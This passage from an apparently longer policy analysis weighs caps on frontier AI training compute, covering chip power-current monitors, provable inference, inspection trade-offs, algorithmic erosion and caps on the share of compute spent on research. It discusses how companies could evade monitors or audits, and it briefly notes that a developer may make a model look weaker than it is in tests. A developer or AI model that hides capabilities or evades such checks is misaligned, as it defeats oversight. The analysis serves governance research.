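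A large secret project also needs staff, who may reveal it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Checking what known chips are doing

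Recent experiments suggest that outsiders could check a chip's work without seeing the owner's code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a graphics chip for 23.4 hours, using a coil that measures it from outside. He built a detector using only examples of permitted work, so he didn't have to predict how an owner might cheat. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

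This laboratory result is impressive, but it isn't yet a working inspection system. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also needs to start from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

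Another approach is to prove mathematically which model a chip has been running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that can prove which model produced a given reply. Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much computing as producing it, but an inspector who asked for proof of one randomly chosen reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the total computing. This doesn't measure training directly, but if a data centre's operator can account for most of its chips' time, less time is left for a secret training run.

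David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that none of these technical tools is ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but Ansari's ratings of the on-chip tools support him. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can check a shutdown reliably because they can see that a machine has no power. But a shutdown also stops every harmless use of the chips, including running finished models for hospitals and businesses, so a cap that depends on it must reduce risk far more to be proportionate.

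### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system catches everything, and science cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists using seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year. The United States, which had once wanted 20, asked for seven.

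Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors a year included five secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one test with three inspections and 31% with seven. No seismologist could have shown that 31% was enough while 14% was not. The United States reduced the number of inspections it asked for from 20 to seven partly because instruments had improved. Politics explains the rest of the reduction, since Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and President Kennedy needed a treaty that the Senate would ratify.

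The three governments never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory, but they kept testing underground for decades. By the same reasoning, governments could start with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which they can largely police with satellites and sales records, and wait to set lower limits until inspection improves.

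How much doubt is tolerable also depends on how much harm one missed breach could do. A single secret nuclear test would not have given either side a decisive advantage, but some supporters of a cap think a single secret training run could kill everyone. They have reason to insist on near certainty that breaches would be caught, which is the standard today's tools are least able to meet. Opponents can exploit this by demanding a level of proof that no agreement has ever offered. It is fairer to compare a cap with having no cap, since no one would then be looking for large training runs.

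### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap would weaken as training became more efficient, even if every developer obeyed it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what once took 9 × 10²⁵. With a sixfold gain each year, it achieves what once took 3.6 × 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold to 60-fold.

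| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁵ FLOP achieves after one year | After two years | Time until it achieves what once took 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 years |

The last column shows how long a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep new models from catching up with the leading ones, if those took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as David Sacks estimates.

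A cap on training compute can slow developers down even if better algorithms weaken it over time. Without a cap, the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year and algorithms become perhaps three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. If a cap held runs to the size of today's largest, only the threefold gain would remain, and two years' worth of ordinary progress would take about four and a half years.

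The cap might also slow progress on algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The evidence is mixed. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No inspector could find every cluster that small. But several of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs, so researchers under a cap might struggle to recognise them.

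Enforcers could lower the cap each year to keep forbidding the same models. A cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or to 2.8 × 10²³ if they improve sixfold. Violations would then be harder to detect. In about two years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate, a project that now takes a month on 10,000 H100s would take a month on only 1,000, and its site could be mistaken for a supermarket.

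### Abilities that a training cap misses

Training compute was a better measure of a model's abilities when nearly all of them came from one long training run. Developers now also get large improvements from post-training (further training on narrower tasks, such as solving mathematical problems) and from letting the finished model work for longer on each question. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem on one attempt in ten, and a computer can check each answer. Given 20 independent attempts, the model has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. This improvement requires no further training, so a cap on training compute would not limit it.

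Developers can also use a large model to teach a small one, as DeepSeek did. Ansari reports several critics who conclude that fixed thresholds will fail. One of them, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing. Another critic found that models far below the usual thresholds can already be dangerous, and that a limit low enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless work in universities and businesses.

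Supporters of a cap have a reasonable reply about run time. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when thousands of chips work on one problem, that may happen only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. *Keep the Future Human* applies the same idea in its speed limit for finished models, which equals about 250,000 H100s running at the speed they usually achieve in practice.

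Compute also remains a useful guide to capability when developers' methods stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures how long a task models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families can handle, judged by the time a skilled person would need. In both families, multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplied task length by a roughly constant factor.

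Compute is a fairly good guide to how a developer's next model will compare with its last, but a much worse guide to which of two companies is more dangerous. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for plain training may create less danger than one that uses 5 × 10²⁴ and adds extensive post-training, yet a cap of 10²⁵ would stop only the first. This weakens the case for forcing a cap more than it weakens the case for testing.

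### Lower caps, research limits and tests

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts revise the cap regularly, with the help of broad ability tests. For example, if a new model used a tenth of the compute to match an older one, they could lower the cap tenfold. The proposal doesn't make the tests the main trigger for a pause, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

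Scher would also restrict research that improves algorithms, because he argues that a lasting halt has to limit algorithms and data as well as compute. He lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including interviews with researchers, AI systems that screen a company's code, and full-time auditors like the inspectors the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would shrink to 12% at most. After two years, a cap of 10²⁵ would then allow the equivalent of at most 1.25 × 10²⁵.

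The cap would then last much longer, but enforcing it would intrude on people far more than a limit on a few companies' largest training runs. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers would live under supervision, and some would face prison for running an experiment or publishing an idea. The supervision may not work for long either, since Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves, and copies of a program are harder to watch than people. He accepts that some of his 28 methods may turn out to be undesirable.

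Governments could also limit what models can do, however developers train them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a ceiling on a combined score from many tests, with outside evaluators testing models inside the company. It also suggests that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after they finish training a model before using it for AI research. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Test scores and perplexity would capture better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. But a developer can only test a model that already exists, and it may be tempted to make the model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project calls all the options it discusses imperfect proxies for risk.

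### Capping the share of compute spent on research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed capping the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research, which would leave the rest for serving customers or for safety research. They define capabilities research broadly to include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with either. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts.

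A company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long and with what code or data. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, convert the different chips into a common unit, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not classed as capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the report. To discourage lying, Dean and Larsen would make the report part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it somewhere with heavier legal penalties, such as the company's financial disclosures.

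In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research cuts that share to about 20%, while the share used to serve customers grows from 19% to 51%. These figures illustrate the method and don't describe a real company.

They think the basic version of the audit would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, 40% more than a cap of 15% allows. Deciding which work counts as capabilities research may be an even bigger problem. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely, and a company has a strong incentive to label its experiments as something else.

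They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by about a year. The estimate assumes that companies can't make much progress with exempt compute, and it depends on the start date and on how much research slows with fewer chips. Suppose that ten times as much compute makes research only 2.5 times as fast, because ideas and staff matter too. A cut from 64% to 15% would then slow research by about 44%, and an explosion that would otherwise have been 15 months away would be about 27 months away. If research slowed in direct proportion to compute, the delay would be about four years.

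Dean and Larsen say that a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The delay is therefore valuable mainly if somebody uses it well, so an enforcer with a plan for the year has a much better case than one that only hopes the danger will look smaller afterwards.

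The proposal also affects whether a harsher cap is necessary. A company under it can keep all its chips busy and may earn more from customers in the short run, so the proposal harms the company less than a ban on large training runs would. If the proposal achieves nearly as much, enforcers can't claim to need the ban. But it may achieve much less, because the limit is a share of the company's chips and grows with the company. A firm with a million H100s could still devote 150,000 of them to capabilities research and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just over six months. A smaller rival could use only 15% of far fewer chips for that research, so the leader would stay ahead.

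*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes dealing with growth by capping the total compute companies put into research and adding a tax that rises with the amount used. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also prefer moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only once AI research is automated enough to pass an agreed danger point. They recommend preparing now, though they aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

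Auditing would help under most of these schemes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company can get around nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody is checking. Forcing developers to disclose how they use their chips is therefore better justified than forcing any particular cap on them, because disclosure burdens them less and produces evidence about whether a cap is needed.

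### If only one country slows down

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose less ground to China than people expect if only American developers had to slow down. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so they would have less to copy. The paper estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

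This is plausible for a mild limit, such as a cap on the share of compute spent on research, but less reassuring about a long halt. If American developers stopped completely, their Chinese rivals would presumably catch up in time, even with nothing new to copy. Without an agreement with China, a national cap can therefore gain months, but probably not many years.

### The closing window

Some supporters of a cap accept that the evidence of danger is weak today but argue that governments should not wait for better evidence. Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to, such as chips spreading to places nobody tracks, algorithms becoming too efficient, and economies coming to depend on AI. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

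A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train such a model but only a few to run it. The model's parameters, about a terabyte of data for the largest downloadable models, are easy to copy. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. After training, enforcers would have to watch a vast number of small computers instead of a few large data centres. Barnett adds that there may be no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore advises governments to act early.

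The argument supports early preparation much more strongly than an early cap. Barnett himself recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund monitoring research, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to rival states. He says these steps would impose fairly small burdens and would not amount to a halt.

Preparation is still coercive if the law requires it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan under which chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. It compares this with the rules for medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that chips would cost a few percent more. The comparison seems right for registration, but the plan would also eventually let either the United States or China remotely halt the chips. Drug inspectors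 have no such power, and other countries would have good reason to fear it.

Suppose buyers spend $400 billion a year on AI chips and registration adds 3% to that bill. Over ten years, registration would cost $120 billion, equal to 12,000 lives valued at $10 million each. Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people is 1 in 1,000, and that registration raises the chance of preventing it later by ten percentage points. Registration would then avert 800,000 expected deaths. On these invented figures, it would be worth its cost if the risk of catastrophe were above about 1 in 67,000. Governments can therefore justify registration on much weaker evidence than they would need to stop a training run.

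A developer that refuses a cap can fairly object to any stronger use of the argument. If nobody can see the point of no return, anyone can claim at any time that it is near. A government that accepted this claim as a reason for a cap would never have to produce better evidence. The objection is weaker against a short cap that expires unless officials show what they have learned.

Imposing a cap too early can also make a later one harder to enforce. Ansari describes a model of export controls in which very strict rules push the rival country to develop its own chips faster. If a premature cap led China and others to build chip factories that no outsider could inspect, the governments that imposed it would lose their easiest way to enforce another.
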